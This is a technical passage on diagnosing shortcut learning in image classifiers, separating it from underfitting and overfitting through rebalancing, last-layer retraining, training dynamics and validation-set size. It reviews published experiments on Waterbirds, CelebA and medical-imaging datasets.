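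### Removing the correlation from the training data

If the background causes the errors, a network trained without the correlation should do better on the balanced split, with most of the improvement on conflicting photographs. Its accuracy on the confounded held-out set may fall slightly because it hasn't learned to use the background, which helps predict the label there. If the network only underfits or overfits, removing the correlation should change little, provided the amount of data stays the same.

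Subsampling Waterbirds to balance its groups leaves only 224 training images, and a network trained on so few will overfit more. The right comparison is a network trained on 224 images in the original proportions, about 11 of them conflicting. Sagawa and colleagues' noise control avoids this problem because it doesn't change the number of examples.

Xiao and colleagues also kept the number of images constant. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points compared with training on the originals. When every background came from a particular wrong class, the gain was 22.3 points. Part of the gain may come from practice with pasted images, and training on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds would show how large that part is.

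*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) combined this test with all three kinds of evaluation set. One task was again to detect pleural effusion, with sex as the spurious feature. The training data had 10,400 images in each agreeing group and 546 in each conflicting group. The other task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick writing as the spurious feature. Rebalanced training repeated the images in the conflicting groups until all groups were the same size.

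| Task and training | Confounded held-out | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion (AUC), original mix | 98.5 | 80.5 | 45.8 |
| Effusion (AUC), rebalanced | – | 90.0 | 79.8 |
| Digits (accuracy), original mix | 98.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 |
| Digits (accuracy), rebalanced | – | 91.5 | 88.4 |

The effusion network did very well on new images with the same mix as the training set, so overfitting can't explain its AUC of 45.8% on the inverted set, which is worse than guessing. Rebalancing raised that figure by 34 points without adding new images. This is strong evidence that the network relied on sex. The remaining difference between the balanced and inverted sets doesn't show how much reliance is unavoidable, because each conflicting image appeared about 19 times and the network may have memorised many of them.

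The gap formula doesn't apply to the effusion results, because AUC compares pairs of images, but it does apply to the digits. The balanced and inverted accuracies give an A of 94.3% and a B of 78.5%, so accuracy on test images with the training mix should be 93.5%. The measured accuracy on confounded held-out digits was 98.2%, so about 4.7 points of the drop to the balanced set must have another cause. It may be that the held-out digits came from the training collection and the other two sets from the test collection. After rebalancing, A − B fell from 15.8 to 6.9 points.

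Müller and colleagues also tested methods that leave the data unchanged but penalise the network when its features for the disease carry information about sex. The best of these methods lowered the confounded held-out AUC to 93.8% but raised the inverted AUC to 87.7%. Both changes are in the direction expected if the original network relied on sex as a shortcut.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

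A developer can also train networks at different values of p and plot A − B against p. The curve should rise with p if the networks rely on the shortcut, and stay roughly flat if they only underfit or overfit. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, swapping one of two mirror-image backgrounds for the other changes the log-odds by 2 log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8 and 5.9 at 0.95.

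The curve also separates shortcut reliance from group difficulty. At p = 0.5 the background doesn't predict the label, so any remaining gap must come from harder photographs, worse labels or some other difference. Only the rise above that level is due to the correlation. The evaluation set has to stay the same for every p, and the curve should show A − B, not the drop from confounded held-out to balanced accuracy, which also contains the factor p − q.

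*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a small patch, added to pictures of dogs, as the spurious feature. The researchers trained a network at each of 17 proportions of patched dogs, from none to all, and tested it on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as the proportion rose. The drop for dogs could also come from having fewer unpatched dogs to learn from. The drop for ships is better evidence of shortcut reliance because the training pictures of ships never changed. The network trained without any patches shows how much accuracy is lost just from covering part of a ship.

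*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) similarly reports that worst-group accuracy rose with the number of conflicting training examples in CelebA and two collections of medical images. Here too, the smallest group grew as the correlation weakened, so less overfitting on that group would produce the same trend. Holding the number of conflicting examples fixed and varying only the agreeing ones can separate the effect of overfitting from that of shortcut reliance. Müller and Berens also found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the training data were confounded.

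### Shortcut testing when the feature may be relevant

Some features are partly legitimate clues. A patient's age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to use it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. By fair they mean that error rates don't change with age.

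For each dataset, researchers trained 125 networks (25 settings with five random starts each) to detect a disease and predict age from the same internal features. The settings varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged age information in those features. The researchers then checked whether networks with more age information were also less fair, because a network can carry age information without using it to detect the disease.

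In the original chest X-rays, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. Brown and colleagues also made a biased version with an 11-year difference and a balanced version with similar ages. They measured age information by a network's error in predicting age, so a negative correlation between that error and unfairness indicates a shortcut. The correlation was −0.668 in the biased data, −0.224 in the original data and 0.116 in the balanced data, where it wasn't statistically significant. The effect of age information on unfairness thus grew with the correlation between age and effusion in the training data.

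Brown and colleagues also applied the test to a classifier of skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network's features carried a lot of information about age, and it often missed acne in older patients. This suggests a shortcut, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. They suggest that the condition may instead look different or be harder to recognise in some patients, or that those patients' labels or images may be worse.

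A weak age shortcut remains possible for acne, because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays. The method can also mislead if the settings barely change the amount of age information or if some age groups are too small to give reliable error rates.

### More data, larger networks and longer training

Developers often plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training examples. If a model is overfitted, adding data from the same confounded distribution should narrow the gap between its accuracy on the training set and on the confounded held-out set. If the model relies on the background, its accuracy should still drop from the confounded held-out set to the balanced set. An underfitted model's accuracy should change little, because its problem isn't a lack of examples.

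Xiao and colleagues varied the size of their training set by a factor of 16. Accuracy rose on all their test sets, but the gap between same-class and random backgrounds stayed almost the same, as we would expect if the extra data reduced overfitting and left the shortcut in place. A gap that closed with more data would be harder to interpret, because it could still have come from a shortcut. In the linear example based on Bayat and colleagues' setup, enough data made the model switch from the shortcut to the core feature.

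Raising capacity or training for longer mainly tests for underfitting. If the model was underfitted, accuracy should rise on both the training set and the confounded held-out set. If only training accuracy rises, the model is probably memorising. Looking at the groups separately helps, because a network may memorise mainly the rarest ones. Sagawa and colleagues' networks did this, and the networks in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) often did too.

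Increasing a network's size can either reduce or increase its reliance on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) used an artificial task in which the core rule was complex and the spurious one easy to learn. Larger networks lost less accuracy when the correlation broke, for tasks of the same difficulty, and networks of the same size relied more on the spurious feature as the task became harder. The small networks apparently used the shortcut because they couldn't learn the core rule well enough. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with reweighted training, however, larger networks did worse on the rarest groups. An improvement with size therefore suggests that the model was too small, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

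The table shows what to expect from each test when only one cause is present.

| Test | Underfitting | Overfitting | Shortcut reliance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only the spurious feature in new examples | Few answers change | Few answers change | Many answers change to the class that the new feature suggests | The edit damages the example or changes its correct label |
| Train on the spurious feature alone | No prediction | No prediction | Accuracy above chance, though this shows only that the shortcut is available | The edited region leaks the object's size or shape |
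| Remove the correlation from training, at equal sample size | Little change | Little change | Balanced accuracy rises, mostly on conflicting examples | The network memorises repeated examples |
| Vary p in training | A − B stays flat | A − B stays flat | A − B grows with p | The number of conflicting examples changes as well |
| Add data from the same confounded distribution | Little change | The drop from training to confounded held-out accuracy shrinks | The drop from confounded held-out to balanced accuracy remains | Enough data can make the model abandon the shortcut |
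| Raise capacity or train for longer | Training and confounded held-out accuracy rise | Only training accuracy rises | No fixed prediction | A small network may use the shortcut because the core rule is too complex for it |

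## Whether the core feature was never learned or was learned and outweighed

Suppose two bird classifiers both get 99% right on new photographs where the background agrees with the bird and 20% right where it conflicts. One has learned no features that distinguish a duck from a crow, so it has underfitted the core feature. The other has learned such features but gives the background more weight in its decision. Accuracies on fixed splits don't separate the two cases, which need different remedies. The first classifier has to learn features of the birds, while the second only has to reweight features it already has.

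In most image classifiers, the early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the bird contributes 1 point towards the correct answer and the background contributes 2 points towards whichever class it suggests, a photograph whose background suggests the wrong class scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified. Lowering the background's weight enough would correct the answer without changing any feature.

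Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that for networks trained on Waterbirds, the score for a full image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird on plain grey and for the background alone. A network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on full images and 93.7% on birds against grey. Even a network trained without conflicting images reached 94% on grey, but only 38.4% on full images.

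A control in the same experiment shows why the full-image figure is hard to interpret. A network trained only on birds against grey had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on full images. It can't have learned any link between background and label, so its errors presumably came from the unfamiliar backgrounds.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining:

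1. Train the whole network with ERM on the confounded training set and measure its worst-group accuracy.
2. Freeze all the layers except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group, and compute the frozen network's features for each example.
4. Fit a new linear classifier from these features to the labels, and measure worst-group accuracy again on the test set.

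They repeated the fit on ten random samples, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the weights. Besides the datasets already described, they used CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
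|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

In 2022 these results were about as good as those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

The procedure is a kind of linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's frozen features to test what information they contain. High accuracy after retraining means the features encode the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe can also predict the background from the features, but this doesn't show that the network uses the background in its decisions.

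Step 3 requires examples that the network was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they refitted it on held-out images. The network had already fitted the conflicting training images, so their features differed from those of new images of the same kind.

The same study appears to contain an example of each state. Without pretraining, the Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy rose from 6.9% before refitting to 53.9% after, which is barely above chance, so it probably never learned much about birds from its 4,795 images. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the accuracy of a network without pretraining rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, so it had learned about hair colour but given it too little weight.

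A failure to recover is weaker evidence than a recovery, because the network may represent the core feature in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the balanced set may be too small for retraining to find the right weights. On Waterbirds, the last layer has 2,048 input features and is retrained on about 500 examples. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 92.9% with the penalty that removes features and 87.7% without it.

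### Where the features came from

The opposite worry is that the network learned about birds from the tiny balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training all the layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, so a network can't learn to recognise birds from those images alone.

Pretraining, however, can supply the core feature. The standard Waterbirds network starts from weights learned on ImageNet, which includes many birds. When the researchers skipped the Waterbirds training set and fitted only a last layer to the ImageNet features, worst-group accuracy was already 88.7%. Training on Waterbirds raised it by about 4 points, to 92.9%. This recovery shows that the network represents birds, but not that it learned to do so from the confounded data. On CelebA, the same procedure gave 73.1%, so training on the target data contributed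 more.

This also helps to explain the strongly penalised Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues, whose worst-group accuracy was only 21.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a similar network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and refitting its last layer raised this to 88.0%. The network evidently had usable bird features, even though its group accuracies alone suggest that it failed to learn the birds. However, 88.0% is no better than ImageNet features achieve without any training on Waterbirds.

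To rule out pretraining as the explanation, they also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom half was the core feature, and it showed a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. When the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but refitting the last layer often let the network classify the bottom half well.

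For a baseline, they trained networks on the top halves alone and refitted the last layer to classify the bottom halves. Baseline accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. The network trained on both halves did clearly better only for 7s and 9s, with 99%. Its high refitted accuracy for clothes was no evidence that it had learned anything about clothes, because features for recognising a 0 or a 1 worked about as well. When 1% or 5% of the training images conflicted, refitted accuracy beat the baseline on all three tasks.

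So the baseline is the refitted accuracy of a network that could not have learned the core feature from the training data. For a pretrained network, this is the pretrained version before any further training.

Sometimes the main limit is the features a network has learned. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, which can be tested with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a standard ResNet-50 chose either the shape's class or the texture's class, it chose the shape's 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images gave 81.4%. The original features contained some information about shape, but refitting the last layer could not close most of the gap.

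### Which design choices affect the features

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods by retraining the last layer of each network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1–2 points after retraining. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mainly from a better last layer. Consistent with this, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks.

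Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights reached 56% on Waterbirds after retraining, compared with 94% for one pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. Pretraining raised the score from 28% to 44% on satellite photographs, but only from 86% to 88% on CelebA. Strong regularisation did not consistently improve the features.

Waterbirds was a poor test of what a network learns from confounded data. A larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that has many of the same bird species as classes, reached 94% without seeing the Waterbirds training set and 94.3% after training on it. On CelebA, training on the target data improved every network tested.

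Izmailov and colleagues also found that accuracy on the training distribution predicted worst-group accuracy after retraining almost perfectly across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, each extra point of average accuracy went with about 4 extra points of worst-group accuracy. A network can score high on confounded data while still relying on the background, but among these networks a higher score did indicate better bird features. The relationship was weak for chest X-rays, where retraining often did little.

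### What a recovery leaves open

Higher worst-group accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the spurious feature caused the original errors. Balancing the groups also balances the classes, so retraining can correct a general preference for the more common class. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports results that seem to be an example of this. The researchers trained a network to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. Almost half of the benign training images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. For testing, the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images.

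| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy, defined as accuracy on the group that did worst beforehand, by 21 points. But the original network had missed about as many malignant lesions without a patch as with one, so the patch doesn't explain those errors. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by 7.5 to 1 in training, which would bias a network towards answering "benign". Most of the apparent recovery was a shift towards answering "malignant". Among images without patches, accuracy rose 21 points on malignant lesions but fell 17 on benign ones, so the average of the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

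The new last layer may have learned another shortcut, which is to tell real patches from pasted ones. It did best on images with patches, getting 95.8% and 98.6% right, and in those images the benign cases had real patches while the malignant ones had pasted patches. Maps of where each feature responds are also consistent with the layer still relying on patches. Le and colleagues found features that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one, and retraining kept some of them. They caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

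*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining the last layer on held-out examples can help the worst group even if those examples come from the training data and their groups are unequal in size. A useful control is therefore to retrain the last layer on the same number of held-out examples, with classes balanced but the spurious correlation left in place. If group-balanced retraining does better than this control, the difference is better evidence that the original last layer gave the spurious feature too much weight.

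### Predictivity and availability

A network may give the spurious feature too much weight because that feature is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the bird data, the background's predictivity is p, the share of agreeing examples.

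In the main experiment, each input contained two hidden numbers. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, while the sign of the shortcut number matched it less often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. When it was 64 times as large as the core number and predicted the label 85% of the time, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This excess reliance was small in linear networks, appeared with a single layer of nonlinear units, and grew with more layers.

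This seems to conflict with the linear model of Bayat and colleagues, which did favour an enlarged shortcut. But that model could memorise the exceptions through noise, whereas these networks had 3,200 training examples and only two informative directions in the input.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a condition for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is its average distance from the decision boundary before scaling. This distance rises with predictivity, from about 1.04 at 85% to about 1.28 at 90%, so the network is more sensitive to the 85% feature once that feature is more than 1.24 times as large as the 90% one. The derivation assumes data with little spread and approximates the network's behaviour. The difference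 in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the condition gives the direction of the bias but indicates little about its size.

As p rose, accuracy on conflicting Waterbirds images fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or removed the background's colour. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird.

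That may depend on the network, though. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that a pretrained network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% for the original task, so this network apparently relied on birds as a shortcut almost as much as it relied on backgrounds.

Availability is also hard to measure separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of availability based on a network's early learning rose with the strength of the correlation. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later.

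### Which feature comes first

At the start of training, every example has about the same influence on the network's weights. All examples push the network towards the core feature. The fraction p whose spurious feature agrees with the label also push it towards the spurious feature, while the conflicting 1 − p push against it, so the net push towards the spurious feature is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The same factor appears in the condition of Fazla and Hashemi's theorem on early learning. When the condition holds, their simplified network does worse on average than a coin toss on conflicting examples for some time after training begins. The theorem doesn't cover how long this lasts or what happens afterwards.

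*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process for longer in a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature and equals the label in a fraction p of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

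The first two numbers predict the label only in combination, so the network has to learn them as a pair, which is the core feature. The third number, the spurious feature, is predictive by itself, and its weight starts growing almost at once. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the spurious one has a head start that increases with the square root of d. Once the network is confident about the examples where the two features agree, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the large spurious weight suppresses the growth of the core feature.

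LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with enough training for the network to have learned the XOR rule if there were no shortcut. Every training step uses new examples, so memorisation cannot explain the result. The network relies entirely on the shortcut and has underfitted the core feature.

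The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it doesn't apply to a fixed share such as 5%. With a large enough fixed share, simulated networks learned the rule later. The average margin (how strongly the score favours the correct label) rose steadily for agreeing examples. For conflicting examples, it fell below zero and then recovered, until the network classified both groups perfectly. The spurious feature weakened but did not disappear, and separate units carried the two features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had reported the same separation and persistence, which helps explain why changing the last layer can work.

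A simplified single-unit version shows how the delay depends on p. The spurious feature first grows until its contribution to the score matches what the correlation justifies, which is log(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.9 at p = 0.95. The conflicting examples then keep the loss high enough for the core feature to grow. If the core weight starts at 0.01, cutting the share of conflicting examples from 5% to 1% makes the core feature take about three times as long to overtake the spurious one.

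Networks don't always learn spurious features in the first few epochs. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built two versions of an image dataset, one with a spurious feature that networks learn early and one with a more varied spurious feature that they learn later, though still before the core feature. ERM's worst-group accuracy was low on both, at 21.9% and 29.3%.

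*Just Train Twice* trains a first network, then gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong, assuming these are the conflicting ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the early feature and 55.8% with the later one. The later feature was harder to detect from the first network's mistakes but not harder to deal with in general, since balancing the groups using their true labels gave 64.4% with the early feature and 69.9% with the later one.

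### Group accuracy over training time

A classifier often learns the spurious feature first, so training can look nearly complete before it has learned the core feature. The table shows a hypothetical bird classifier trained with p = 0.95 and two possible outcomes of training it longer.

| Stage | All training | Conflicting, training | Conflicting, new | Agreeing, new | Confounded held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
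| Early | 86.0 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 86.0 |
| Shortcut learned | 94.3 | 5 | 5 | 99 | 94.3 |
| Later, if it learns the core feature | 100 | 100 | 95 | 99 | 98.8 |
| Later, if it memorises the exceptions | 100 | 100 | 55 | 99 | 96.8 |

Between the first two stages, overall accuracy rises by 8 points while accuracy on conflicting photographs falls. A developer who stops at 94.3% because progress has slowed gets a model that classifies photographs almost entirely by their background. With longer training, the two outcomes have the same training accuracy. They differ by 2 points on the confounded held-out set and by 40 points on new conflicting photographs.

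Real networks can do some of both. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network for Waterbirds gained 93 percentage points of accuracy on its worst group's training images between early stopping and convergence, but only 53 points on new images of that group.

The 53-point gain on new images could mean that the network learned to recognise the birds or that it gave more weight to bird features it already had. Pretraining makes the second explanation more likely. Izmailov and colleagues found that the length of training had little effect on worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, so a pretrained network stopped early probably represents the core feature but gives more weight to the spurious one. The XOR network starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained features to reweight.

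A developer can check whether the network has learned the core feature by saving copies of it during training and refitting the last layer of each. If refitted accuracy on new conflicting examples is high from the start while accuracy with the original last layer rises, the last layer is learning to use features the network already had. If both rise together, the network is learning the core feature. If only accuracy on the conflicting training examples rises, the network is memorising them.

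## How the make-up and size of the validation set affect the diagnosis

Developers use validation data to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so these data help to determine which model they diagnose. The data also supply one of the accuracies used in the diagnosis.

### Which model each kind of validation set selects

Accuracy on a confounded held-out set is pA + (1 − p)B. At p = 0.95, A counts 19 times as much as B, so a model that gains one point on agreeing photographs can lose 19 points on conflicting ones without falling behind. On a balanced set, A and B count equally. Suppose training has produced two bird classifiers:

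| Classifier | A | B | Confounded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on the background | 99 | 55 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
| Relies mostly on the bird | 95 | 90 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

A developer with a confounded validation set picks the first classifier and sees no problem until the balanced test, where accuracy falls by almost 20 points. The second classifier would have lost about 2 points. The size of the test drop therefore depends partly on the selection rule, even when the training runs are the same.

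With a balanced validation set, the developer picks the second classifier, but its validation score now tends to overstate its accuracy because the developer used that score to choose it. If 20 candidates are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Real candidates are scored on the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes, so the excess is usually smaller.

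Neither memorised training images nor the broken correlation can explain a gap between balanced validation and balanced test accuracy, because both sets are new to the network and the correlation is absent from both. The remaining explanations are model selection, sampling error and other differences between the sets.

A random split would have left the Waterbirds validation set skewed, so Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to compare training methods using stable settings. They expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier on a skewed set. They could not make new examples of the rare groups in MultiNLI, so they enlarged its validation and test sets to 20% and 30% of the data, from about 5% each in the standard split.

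### A study with two validation images per rare group

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender examined the less convenient case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the correlation is also present in the validation set. They used five image datasets:

- Squares: artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
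- Smiling: CelebA faces with an added watermark, whose opacity is the spurious feature.
- Blond: the same hair-colour task as in the earlier CelebA experiments.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious feature.

Every dataset except Follicles was built in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of each class, so each of the two conflicting groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature and the other is split 98 to 2, so only one group is rare. The test sets are much larger, and those for Squares, Smiling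 and Camelyon17 have groups of equal size. Follicles keeps its natural proportions in the training, validation and test sets.

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM on each dataset for up to 300 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. The table gives the results before any correction. "Group average" is the plain mean of the four group accuracies.

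| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Group average, validation | Group average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, validation | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 97.5 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0 | 92.0 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 89.8 | 94.0 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
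| Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 100.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 38.2 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100.0 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100.0 | 99.0 | 55.3 | 75.0 | 55.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100.0 | 88.5 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
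| Follicles | 89.4 | 89.3 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 72.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 48.1 |

(The paper prints the worst-group validation accuracy for asymmetric Camelyon17 as 0.5. It must mean 50%, because a group average of 77.5% would otherwise be impossible.)

The networks trained on symmetric Squares and asymmetric Smiling both reach 100% training accuracy but only 50% to 60% on a balanced test set. Accuracy on a confounded validation set, which keeps the training correlation, shows that the causes of the drop differ. The Squares network loses 2.5 points on new images with the correlation and another 46.4 when the correlation is removed, so nearly all of its drop comes from the shortcut. The Smiling network loses 22.5 points and then another 18.1, so it overfits badly as well as relying on the shortcut.

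Judging by its group accuracies, the symmetric Smiling network correctly classified only 3 of the 16 training images that conflict with the shortcut. It might have memorised the rest with longer training, as most of the other networks did, but this version had the highest validation accuracy, and 98% of the validation images agree with the shortcut.

A group of two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and each of its images moves the group average by 12.5 points. In symmetric Camelyon17, the validation group average is 75.0% because the network got both images right in one conflicting group and both wrong in the other. On the test set, its group average is 55.3%. The worst group scores 9.2%, and the other conflicting group probably scores between 12% and 20%, given that the network made no mistakes on agreeing validation images. At that accuracy, getting both validation images right is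 luck, perhaps helped by choosing the best of up to 300 epochs.

### What few validation examples did to the corrections

Delzer and Bender then applied five correction methods to the same networks: group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer, has a teacher label them, and trains on those whose true class has stayed the same. For every method except CFKD, they chose settings and stopping times by the group average on the validation set.

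Those averages were consistently too high and were sometimes highest for the wrong model. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the correction after the first layer, while test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. On Squares, where two images represent a group fairly well, choosing by validation accuracy gave the right layer. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model had a test group average of 76.6%, while a rejected one that differed only in how it estimated the direction had 81.1%.

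When a validation set has few conflicting images, trying more settings makes it more likely that a model will score well on them by chance. A model that gets half of new conflicting images right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four conflicting validation images right. If a search covers 100 such models and their errors are independent, about six will get all four right. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC needed large searches. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had few settings to tune, and Delzer and Bender think this is probably why group DRO gave steadier results.

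They also repeated the corrections with inferred group labels, which they obtained by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network. On symmetric Squares, only 3 of the 1,000 inferred labels were wrong, but the worst-group test accuracy of RR-ClArC was 75.2% with the inferred labels and 53.6% with the true ones. One wrong label can matter when a validation group has two images, but a 22-point advantage for slightly worse labels looks mostly like chance. Differences of that size between methods in the study are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Clustering made more serious errors on symmetric Smiling, where only 20% of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

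CFKD had the highest test group average on six of the nine datasets, including symmetric Squares, where it reached 94.5% and last-layer retraining reached 52.1%. These two figures are not a fair measure of either method in general. CFKD had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Last-layer retraining had to use 32 training images because there were no spare held-out ones, and the network had usually fitted all of them already, which left almost no loss to reduce. On Follicles, where 372 images were available for retraining and the network had not fitted them all, last-layer retraining raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

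### The standard error of a group accuracy

If a model's true accuracy on a group is B and the evaluation set contains n independent examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(B(1 − B)/n). The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land. With n = 56 and B = 0.6, the standard error is √(0.24/56), or about 6.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 73%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

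| Rare group | n | Standard error at B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting validation group in Delzer and Bender | 2 | 34.6 |
| Waterbirds on land, if validation had the training proportions | 13 | 13.6 |
| Waterbirds on land, training | 56 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land, actual validation set | 133 | 4.2 |
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | 1.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies, with standard errors, of 63.7 ± 1.9% on Waterbirds and 47.8 ± 3.7% on CelebA for their tuned ERM networks. CelebA is by far the larger dataset, but its standard error implies only about 180 test images in the worst group.

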